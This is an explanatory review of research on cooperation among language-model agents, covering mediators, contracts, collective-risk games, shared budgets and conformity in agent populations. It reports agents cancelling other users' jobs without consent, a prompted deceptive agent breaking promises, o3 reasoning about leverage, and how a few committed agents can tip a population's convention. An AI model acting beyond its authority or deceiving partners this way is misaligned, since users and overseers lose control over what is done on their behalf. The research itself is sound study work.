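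A payment contract changes how many points each choice earns. Suppose both players sign a contract that lets anyone who cooperates collect 1.5 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, both end up with 1.5. Cooperating is now better than defecting whether the other player cooperates (2 instead of 1.5) or defects (1.5 instead of 1), so the players don't need to trust each other once they have signed.

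Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable mediator or payment contract can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repeated play can do the same if the players are likely enough to keep playing, and so can reputation if they know enough about each other's past.

But universal defection remains an equilibrium. A player who expects the other to ignore the mediator or reject the contract gains nothing by delegating or signing, just as in Tabarrok's town where everyone had to sign. The players also have to settle on one of many possible mediators or contracts, and the theorem does not cover how they do this.

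### What six language models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested which devices work in practice using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a pricing game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other, and a trust game between an investor and a partner who can keep the returns.

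In the repetition condition, the same players met repeatedly, while in the reputation condition, partners changed every round and each player saw the new partner's record. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

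| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player public good | All games, after users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 77 | 33 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 41 | 17 | – |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 23 | 36 | 10 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 83 | 47 | 100 |
| Payment contract | 80 | 84 | 88 | 100 |

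Without a device, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually abandon models that score badly. In the unmodified games this drives out the cooperative models, but with mediators and contracts it drives out the models that use them poorly. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models score better by cooperating under these devices, though a mixed group of models might not cooperate straight away.

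Mediation worked almost as well as contracts in games with two players but much worse in games with three. One likely reason is that a mediator that requires everyone to delegate fails if one player stays out, whereas a good payment contract, once all have accepted it, makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. The models also designed worse mediators for the public-goods game, and some misused good ones. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

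Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received under full cooperation. These averages varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a contract can help the group while hurting an agent that signs carelessly.

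As a check, Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt, where the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player. The ranking was different in this game. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.7 without a device, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with a mediator, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with reputation. Weaker models had trouble with the contracts, which may have complicated a game where nobody needed to be paid to cooperate. So contracts look most useful against free-riding, while a record of past behaviour may be enough to overcome a coordination failure.

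Newer models are no more cooperative by default. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that eight of nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time in a single prisoner's dilemma. They then told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. An agent that expects the other to choose as it does can reason that cooperating earns 2 points and defecting only 1.

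This worked much less well with more than two players. If a project needs everybody, and each other member independently follows your choice with a probability of 95%, the chance that everyone else follows is 95% in a pair but 0.6% in a group of 100. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, which would make them easy to deceive.

### When one member of a large group refuses

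The most encouraging result for a larger group comes from *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Ng and Shen put 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 into a barter market. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and benefited only from the other two. An agent that received an offer could take the goods and give nothing in return. They compared eight set-ups over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 disruptive agents, and mediation held up best. They then spent six rounds improving the disruptive agents' instructions, but the strongest attack cut the honest agents' gains by only 13.3%.

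However, every trade in this market had just two parties, so if one agent refused the mediator, other pairs could still use it. With a shared good, one refusal can stop everyone from using the mediator.

In a group of 100 where a $10 gift brings each member $0.30, the gift creates $30 in total, as in the first section's group of ten. If the mediator pays only when all 100 delegate, no selfish member has a reason to refuse, because refusing stops the whole scheme. But the scheme also stops if one member opposes the project, holds out for a bribe or has a computer crash. The other 99 then keep their money but get nothing. If each member independently fails to delegate 5% of the time, all 100 will delegate only 0.6% of the time.

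The mediator could instead pay for everyone who delegates as long as at least *m* do. This protects the group against accidents but lets some people free-ride. If *m* is 90 and the others each delegate 95% of the time, there is about a 1.6% chance that exactly 89 of them delegate and your choice decides the outcome. Otherwise, you will almost certainly save $9.70 by refusing.

| Delegations required | Chance of success if everyone tries to delegate | Chance if members refuse whenever that pays better |
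|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 95 | 62% | 49% |
| 90 | 99% | 23% |
| 50 | almost 100% | less than one in a million |

The last column assumes, as in the dike example, that members cannot arrange who will refuse, so each delegates with the same probability. A requirement of 95 is best in this example and works about half the time. The group could do better if the mediator could distinguish a crashed computer from a deliberate refusal, since it could then excuse accidents and still require everyone else to delegate.

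A payment contract is less fragile once people have signed it. Giving $10 costs the giver $9.70 after the $0.30 return, so a contract that fines signatories more than $9.70 for not giving makes giving their best choice, however many others give. If one computer crashes, the group loses one gift instead of the whole project. But people who never signed owe nothing, so they can free-ride on those who did. The group therefore has to choose how many signatures to require, and faces the same trade-off between accidents and free-riders.

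### Contracts that agents write and cannot break

Agents in real deals would also have to negotiate the terms themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with six models, each playing against a copy of itself. Two players crossed a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's chips. They could promise to give up chips for a partner's later steps, but they failed to keep about a third of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

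The researchers then let the players agree on a contract before the game. In one version, software turned the agreement into code and transferred the chips. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model judged whether it covered each move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and only 46% with one in ordinary language.

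The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Since each player needed two chips, most still had to trade during the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts made half as many extra deals as players with the other kind, and they nearly always cited the contract when they declined to trade. So an incomplete contract can be worse than no contract if the parties treat it as complete.

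On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The models signed most contracts anyway. A shrewder agent in the stronger position might refuse to sign or demand something in return for its help. The results come from two-player games with older models such as GPT-4.1, mostly with one game per board, so they are weak evidence about bargaining in groups.

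*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses how to enforce contracts on AI agents. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all the agent's tools. To send a message or make a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action follows the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. If a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent may believe the email but cannot prove that the new recipient is approved. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee. It pays the agency once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, or refunds the family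 if the visa is refused or the deadline passes.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, and they have checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee depends on the proof checker and the Airlock's software working correctly, and on an accurate description of what each tool does. Someone must also rate the hotels, and in the example the parties agree to accept a language model's ratings. The work presents a design and proofs for one agent under one contract, but does not test how well agents cope with it.

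Such a system is better at preventing forbidden actions than at making anyone contribute. If the travel agent does nothing, the Airlock can only return the money. For a group project, it could secure contributions that members had already deposited, much as a smart contract does. It could also control actions such as releasing documents or making bookings. An Airlock that ran every car charger in a building could hold tenants to a plan for their shared battery, but it could not stop a tenant from running a cable to another socket.

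### When the parties are states

Governments can't be put inside an Airlock, and no world authority can force them to keep an agreement. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a simulation for studying which climate agreements might work under these conditions. Each region is an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its own long-term consumption. In each five-year step, the regions first offer each other deals in which both sides promise minimum emission cuts, and then set their policies.

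Temperatures rose less with these negotiations than without them. But the program made the agreements binding by removing every option that would break them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic, and they suggest letting regions see who has broken an agreement and punish the violators, for example with tariffs.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) lets agents break their agreements and varies the penalty for doing so. The agents are four identical countries that play for 70 simulated years. The results below are for medium climate damage, with three runs at each penalty level.

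| Penalty | Combined result, before penalties (closer to zero is better) | Peak warming | Average cuts agreed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54–1.56 °C | – |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47–1.48 °C | 0.11–0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 °C | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47–1.48 °C | 0.00–0.32 |

Agreements without penalties did worse than a fixed policy of equal effort, which would have scored −87.1. Countries broke a few promises under a low penalty and none under a medium one. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that a high penalty discourages ambitious promises. The evidence for this is weak, since the ranges overlap and peak warming under the high penalty was no higher than under the others, but the benefit of having some penalty is much clearer.

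In this simulation, though, the program collects the penalty. States would need a penalty they could impose themselves, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an entry in a competition based on RICE-N, proposes clubs whose members agree on a minimum level of emissions cuts and put tariffs on goods from regions that do less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such a club sustained itself in the configurations researchers tried in a later version of RICE-N.

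Governments could impose such tariffs without a world authority. But agreements in the competition restricted what regions could do afterwards, so the program also made members impose the tariffs they had promised. Real governments would have to keep choosing to impose them, even though tariffs make imports more expensive for their own people and each government would prefer to leave that cost to the other members.

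## How well do language-model agents coordinate over a shared target or resource?

Agents can use a mediator or a contract only if somebody has set one up, and many will share a budget or a deadline without either. The collective-risk dilemma suggests how they might cope. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games under Milinski's rules, using five models of the kind that companies might run in large numbers. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and must together raise 120 units in ten rounds or risk losing what they have kept. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 110 of their games, at every risk level from 0% to 100%. Milinski's human groups succeeded only half the time even when the risk was 90%.

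### Paying out of habit

This result could come from a simple rule as easily as from skilful coordination. Dividing 120 units by six players and ten rounds gives 2 units per player per round, so six copies that always contribute 2 will reach the target exactly. So will six players who have worked out that, when the risk is high, contributing a fair share is the best reply to five others who do the same. We therefore can't tell from a group of copies which kind of player it contains. The two kinds act differently only when the risk is too low to justify contributing, or when the other players don't all contribute 2.

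Huynh and colleagues tested both. The table covers games among copies at 11 levels of risk. The best possible average across these games is 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average earnings | Main source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | Paying when the risk was low |
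| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | Missing the target |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | Paying after the pool was full |

All the models except Grok paid roughly a fair share at every positive risk, whether it was 10% or 90%. Four of the five also paid at zero risk, where a payment costs the player money and protects nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. Luna was the exception. (Its 70% includes ten zero-risk games in which it rightly paid nothing. It reached the target in 77 of the other 100.)

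The wording of the instructions explains only part of this. The original prompt called the loss a disaster and hinted twice at an equal split, but removing the hints did not lower payments, and most models still paid at zero risk when neutral words replaced the loaded ones. Payments at zero risk fell sharply for Claude, Gemini and Qwen when the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered. Even with that addition, Claude and Gemini paid about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk, as a player very afraid of losing everything might. Only Luna then responded clearly to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

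Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments in the game stayed almost the same.

The models responded to their partners, but clumsily. In one test, five scripted partners paid 4 units every round, enough to fill the pool by the sixth round without the model's help. The best reply was therefore to pay nothing, but no model did so consistently. Claude, Gemini and Luna paid little or nothing once the pool was full, while Grok paid another 16 units on average. Across 1,000 games with various kinds of scripted partners, the models played perfectly in 186, and in all of those the perfect play was also the fair share.

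### One missed payment

A shared habit can still help a group, since six players who each pay 2 every round reach the target without any discussion. But the group can fail if one player's habit differs slightly. Qwen typically paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so a group of six Qwens raised about 108, short of the target. Groups of one Qwen and five Geminis reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

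Skipping the last contribution was a poor way for Qwen to free-ride, because when the risk is high, a player who saves 2 units by making the group fail loses far more than that on average. In groups made up only of copies of itself, Qwen skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were enough. Huynh and colleagues calculate that if Qwen had contributed 2 instead of 0 in the last round, and everyone else had played the same way, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have succeeded.

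Groups that overpay can still succeed after such a lapse, and Claude's groups usually could. The experiments in which people programmed their own agents also showed that imprecise groups need a safety margin. Five Qwens contribute about 90 units in total and one player can add up to 40, so a single Grok helped them succeed in most games. But other models also saved money at Grok's expense. Luna paid only 10.5 units when it played with five Groks.

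Huynh and colleagues used the recorded earnings to simulate whether users would learn to choose better agents if they copied whichever model earned more. If the whole population is one group of six, Qwen wins, because an agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model is chosen at random. If 30 agents mix in random groups of six, Gemini wins at moderate and high risk, because users can then compare themselves with members of other groups, and groups full of Gemini agents do well.

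These results come from one game, played in English ten times per condition, with one model per company. The prompt listed every past payment but not the running total, so addition errors may explain some of the payments made after the pool was full.

### Groups that need half their members

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), up to 256 agents play together. Each sees only how many others contributed in the previous round, whereas agents in a group of six can see what each of the others has contributed. Running a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so the researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. In half of the requests, they used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" to ask for a strategy that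 served the group, and in the other half they asked for a selfish one.

Their version of the collective-risk game has 20 rounds. In each round, an agent either keeps one unit or gives it up. If at least half of the group give, everyone receives two units. The group earns most when exactly half give, because any further gift is wasted.

To see which agents would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copy each other. Each user's agent plays four games in randomly formed groups. The user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

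1 / (1 + e^−(*their payoff* − *own payoff*))

where payoffs run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. Suppose one agent gives in every round and another in the same groups never does. The second ends up a third of the scale ahead, so the giver's user would copy the other with a probability of 58%, and the reverse would happen with a probability of 42%. This is a mild bias, but it acts over 2,000 generations. A small rate of random change keeps every type of agent available.

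The table gives the group's total payoff at the end, with 0% for the lowest possible total and 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective risk, half the group must give | 57% | 23% |
| Public good with even returns | 65% | 4% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, the large groups' 23% is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever gives. The large groups had therefore lost the benefit altogether, and a few agents were still giving in vain. Universal refusal scores above zero because the lowest possible total comes when a group falls one gift short, and nearly half of its members have then given for nothing. In a group of four, universal refusal scores only 14%, so the 57% means that many groups were reaching the target.

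Even in the small groups, 82% of users had selfish agents by the end, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the gap. But selfish agents still give sometimes, and in a small group that can be enough. If each member gives 30% of the time, independently of the others, a group of four gets the two gifts it needs in about 35% of rounds, while a group of 64 gets the 32 it needs in fewer than one round in a thousand.

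Agents instructed to serve the group made a different mistake: they gave too much. When Willis and colleagues ran the code through every possible history of a seven-round game for four players, the prosocial strategies gave between 70% (Gemini) and 91% (GPT) of the time. Some of the extra giving is sensible, because if members can only choose at random, aiming for exactly half of them to give will often fall short. By my calculation from the payoffs, the best probability of giving is about 77% in a group of four and 63% in a group of 64.

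The agents also have no way to settle which of them should stop giving. If 45 of 64 gave in the last round and only 32 needed to, every giver can see that the group would have reached the target without their gift, but the group fails if all 45 stop.

Giving more than the target requires also makes selfish agents look good. An agent that keeps its unit earns three units instead of two and the group still reaches its target, so other users copy the agent. Once the surplus is gone, each further copy puts the target at risk.

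These findings are consistent with the simulation by Huynh and colleagues in which a larger population favoured Gemini. Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and increased the number of people with whom users compared themselves, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that had to reach a target. Willis and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning effort low to save money, and their agents could not talk to each other. They present their results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

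### One agent each, or one for everyone

Real users want specific tasks done, and their agents can usually message each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent serving all the users. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

In one scenario, four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, but their jobs need 288 million. A product launch on Monday depends on Nadia's results, while Rosa says hers can easily wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. Together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, which would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, but most of them need 15 hours to finish. The agents therefore have to cancel some jobs early, and any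 agent can cancel anyone's job.

Averaged over 25 scenarios of this kind, with 4 to 16 users, the groups achieved the following shares of the best possible value.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse, partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Lower participation, later starts and tokens spent on unfinished jobs were all associated with lower scores.

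The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights when this happened usually scored higher than nights in the same scenario when it didn't. This is a problem for anyone designing these agents, because few users would accept the behaviour that helped the group.

Teams achieved more with a lead, and did so without the takeovers. The lead was an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and decided how to spend the budget, while each user kept a separate agent. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others every agent could but was instructed to follow the lead. Both kinds of team beat the leaderless team at every size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with four and eight users beat the single agent too, but teams with sixteen did not.

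The comparison somewhat favors the lead because the instructions differed. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent's instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone. Some of the lead's advantage may come from clearer priorities rather than from the team structure.

Clear priorities helped in two other settings. In one, four users wanted their code changes in a software release, but the shared testing machines could not check them all before the deadline. In the other, a fully booked clinic had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients.

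| Setting and model | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Software release, Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 71% | 95% | 84% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 65% | 92% | 74% |

For the software release, the fix was a lead who announced which change to drop, together with a priority order that every agent knew. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone. The clinic agents needed no lead, but they had instructions to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from any caller, and to make the booking before the call ended. Without these instructions, Opus 5 agents often failed patients although one agent already had all the facts.

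A lead made no difference in the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' problem was timing, because the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request but had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts, putting a lead in charge of ordering worked no better than simply trying again. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate of these reruns from 46% to 73% for Opus 5 and from 30% to 62% for Sonnet 5.

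However, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents working towards a common goal can accomplish more than a single agent in areas such as coding. The agents in *Worse Together*, by contrast, served different people, and each began with only its own user's request.

### What messages do

Letting agents talk raised Opus 5 teams' results on the shared budget from 7% to 30%, but it didn't help in the clinic, where agents could already read each other's patient notes. In the clinic runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't talk and 70% when they could.

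Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents had to communicate to sustain a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a later simulation of this type in which four agents with equal power kept their shared pool nearly full. The pool collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

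Seyedin and colleagues had five copies of a model play a public-goods game with even returns, in which each token contributed earned the giver back only 0.32. On average, agents contributed something in 59% of cases without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private messages. Messages should not affect a purely selfish player in this game, so most of these models were evidently not playing purely selfishly. Qwen Plus came closest, contributing in only 62% of cases even with every channel open and breaking many of its promises. These averages are rough, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of cases in one run and 55.5% in another, both apparently under the same condition without messages.

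*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) fits the theory better. It reports that messages mattered less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, where players only need to trust each other.

The effect of messages also depends on whether the group can shut out a liar. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, assigned different characters to copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software reversed 10% of moves at random, so a player who chose to cooperate could appear to defect. Messages let players explain such accidents. After both players had defected, a neutral player returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages, compared with 9% without them. Deceptive players gained little because their partners stopped cooperating with them.

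The researchers then put four agents in charge of a shared orchard. In each round, an agent could harvest apples or clean up pollution, but cleaning earned it nothing. At least two had to clean in a typical round to stop the pollution from building up. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 apples per round when the agents could not exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean. The others cleaned more, and they could not exclude it from the benefits of a clean orchard.

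The prompt told this agent to deceive, so the experiment shows what a liar could gain but not how often agents lie unprompted. Messages also slightly reduced the total harvest in mixed groups of neutral and benevolent agents because too many of them cleaned, much as the prosocial agents of Willis and colleagues gave too much.

### Does better reasoning make agents more selfish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained to reason before they answer often failed to sustain a public good, while traditional models cooperated about as well as people. If that held in general, agents would cooperate less as they became more capable.

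Later evidence suggests that reasoning matters less. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games with or without reasoning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across successive generations, they fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

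Groups of agents can also fail without any selfish reasoning. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever reasoned about withholding help, but its groups did badly because it was not competent enough at the task. By contrast, the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained 373 mentions of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", even though agents in the study lost nothing by helping others.

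Newer models may cooperate more conditionally rather than less. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The reasoning models based their choices mainly on how the partner played and on its reputation, more than older models did. An agent in a pair can protect itself by refusing to cooperate with an exploitative partner, but this is harder in a large group because withholding a contribution punishes everyone.

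The last round needs particular attention when a group has a target. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Quitting in the last round always earns a player more in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the collective-risk dilemma it can make the player lose almost everything, as happened to Qwen. A selfish agent that added up the pool correctly and acted on the total would make the last contribution whenever the risk was high and the group was 2 units short. With even returns, the same agent would contribute nothing from the start.

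## Do large populations of AI agents agree, and can they be tipped the wrong way?

To reach a shared target, agents have to settle who contributes. Coordination is easier when any choice will do as long as everybody makes the same one, as when a fleet of delivery robots has to keep to the left or to the right. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tests whether language-model agents reach this kind of agreement without a leader, a reward or an instruction to agree.

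Each group began evenly split between two options with meaningless names such as "k" and "z". Software picked one agent at a time, showed it what every other agent currently supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. Most chose whichever option was ahead, so small leads grew.

Let *m* be the first option's lead, which is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports the first option and −1 when everyone supports the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

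½ × [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side 69% of the time if *β* is 2, and 82% of the time if it is 3.75, roughly the value for GPT-4 Turbo.

A majority can last only if *β* is above 1, and complete agreement requires a higher *β*. An agent facing a unanimous group still chooses the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2*β*)). A group of *N* agents becomes unanimous quickly only if this happens less than about once in *N* choices, which requires *β* to be above about half the natural logarithm of *N*. In most models *β* fell as groups grew, so groups above a certain size could not reach full agreement in practice. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o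 and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

A group larger than the limit may still agree for most practical purposes. When *β* is about 1.7, the value at which the limit is 30 agents, a very large group would settle with roughly 96% of agents on one side and 4% on the other.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones could agree in larger groups, so current models may well have higher limits. But the test left out most of what makes coordination hard. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that it had no correct answer, memory, reward, unequal information or practical consequence. The agents also had no conflicting interests, unlike the teams of four to sixteen that struggled to share a budget between their users. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial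 intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the final version of the study added "via majority following" to its title, which describes the result more exactly.

### Conventions with a hidden favourite

Agents can also develop conventions when they have a reason to agree and interact with only one partner at a time. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired 24 agents at random. Both partners picked a name from a list of ten, gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one name after about 15 rounds. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a name.

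Some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After two failed matches, a Llama 3.1 agent whose latest partner had said "M" chose M 85% of the time. With the names swapped, so that the latest partner had said "Q", it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated as agents met.

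They also measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. With Llama 3, 2% of the group could replace the weaker name with the stronger one. With Llama 2, replacing the stronger name took 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Someone who wants to tip such a population therefore needs to know which convention it already favors.

Critics objected that the models might just be reproducing descriptions of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups developed preferences that single agents lacked, and that small committed minorities overturned conventions. The objection matters for anyone using these agents to study how human conventions arise, but less for safety, because deployed agents would have the same training.

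In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the work to much larger groups. They recorded how each model responds to every possible memory and simulated agents from those records. Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes created one and sometimes reversed it. For example, single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. Above a certain size, groups of the same model that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer could therefore predict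 what a large population will do, but only by testing groups rather than single agents.

### How a group gets stuck with the option its members disfavour

With meaningless names, it makes no difference which one wins. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing positions instead, most of them political, on which models often do lean one way. Nine models followed the same procedure as in the k-and-z experiment, and the probability of choosing the first position was close to

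½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where *h* is the model's bias towards that position. Bias works like an extra lead. If *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split responds as an unbiased one would to a split of 55–45.

A large group comes to rest where its lead reproduces itself:

*m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))

When *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, the equation has three solutions, at which about 99%, 40% and 3.5% of agents support the first position. As in the threshold models of human groups, the outer two are stable and the middle one is a tipping point. A group that starts evenly split moves to the first position, which its members favour. But if fewer than 40% support that position at the start, conformity outweighs bias and nearly everyone ends up on the other side. If *h* were above about 0.27, the lower stable solution would not exist, and the group would move to the favoured position from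 any starting split.

Suppose 50 agents have settled on the favoured position, and someone adds agents that always state the other one. According to the paper's equations, 15 are enough to remove the upper resting point, so the group moves to the lower one. It stays there after the 15 leave, because 3.5% is a resting point without them too. Moving the group back would take only six committed agents, because the bias favours their position, but someone would first have to notice that the group had moved.

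The number of committed agents needed varies widely with *β* and *h*. The percentages in the table are their share of the enlarged group.

| Conformity *β* | Committed agents needed to tip 50 unbiased agents | Needed if the 50 lean towards their present position (*h* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 (9%) | 10 (17%) |
| 2 | 10 (17%) | 15 (23%) |
| 3.75 | 20 (29%) | 26 (34%) |

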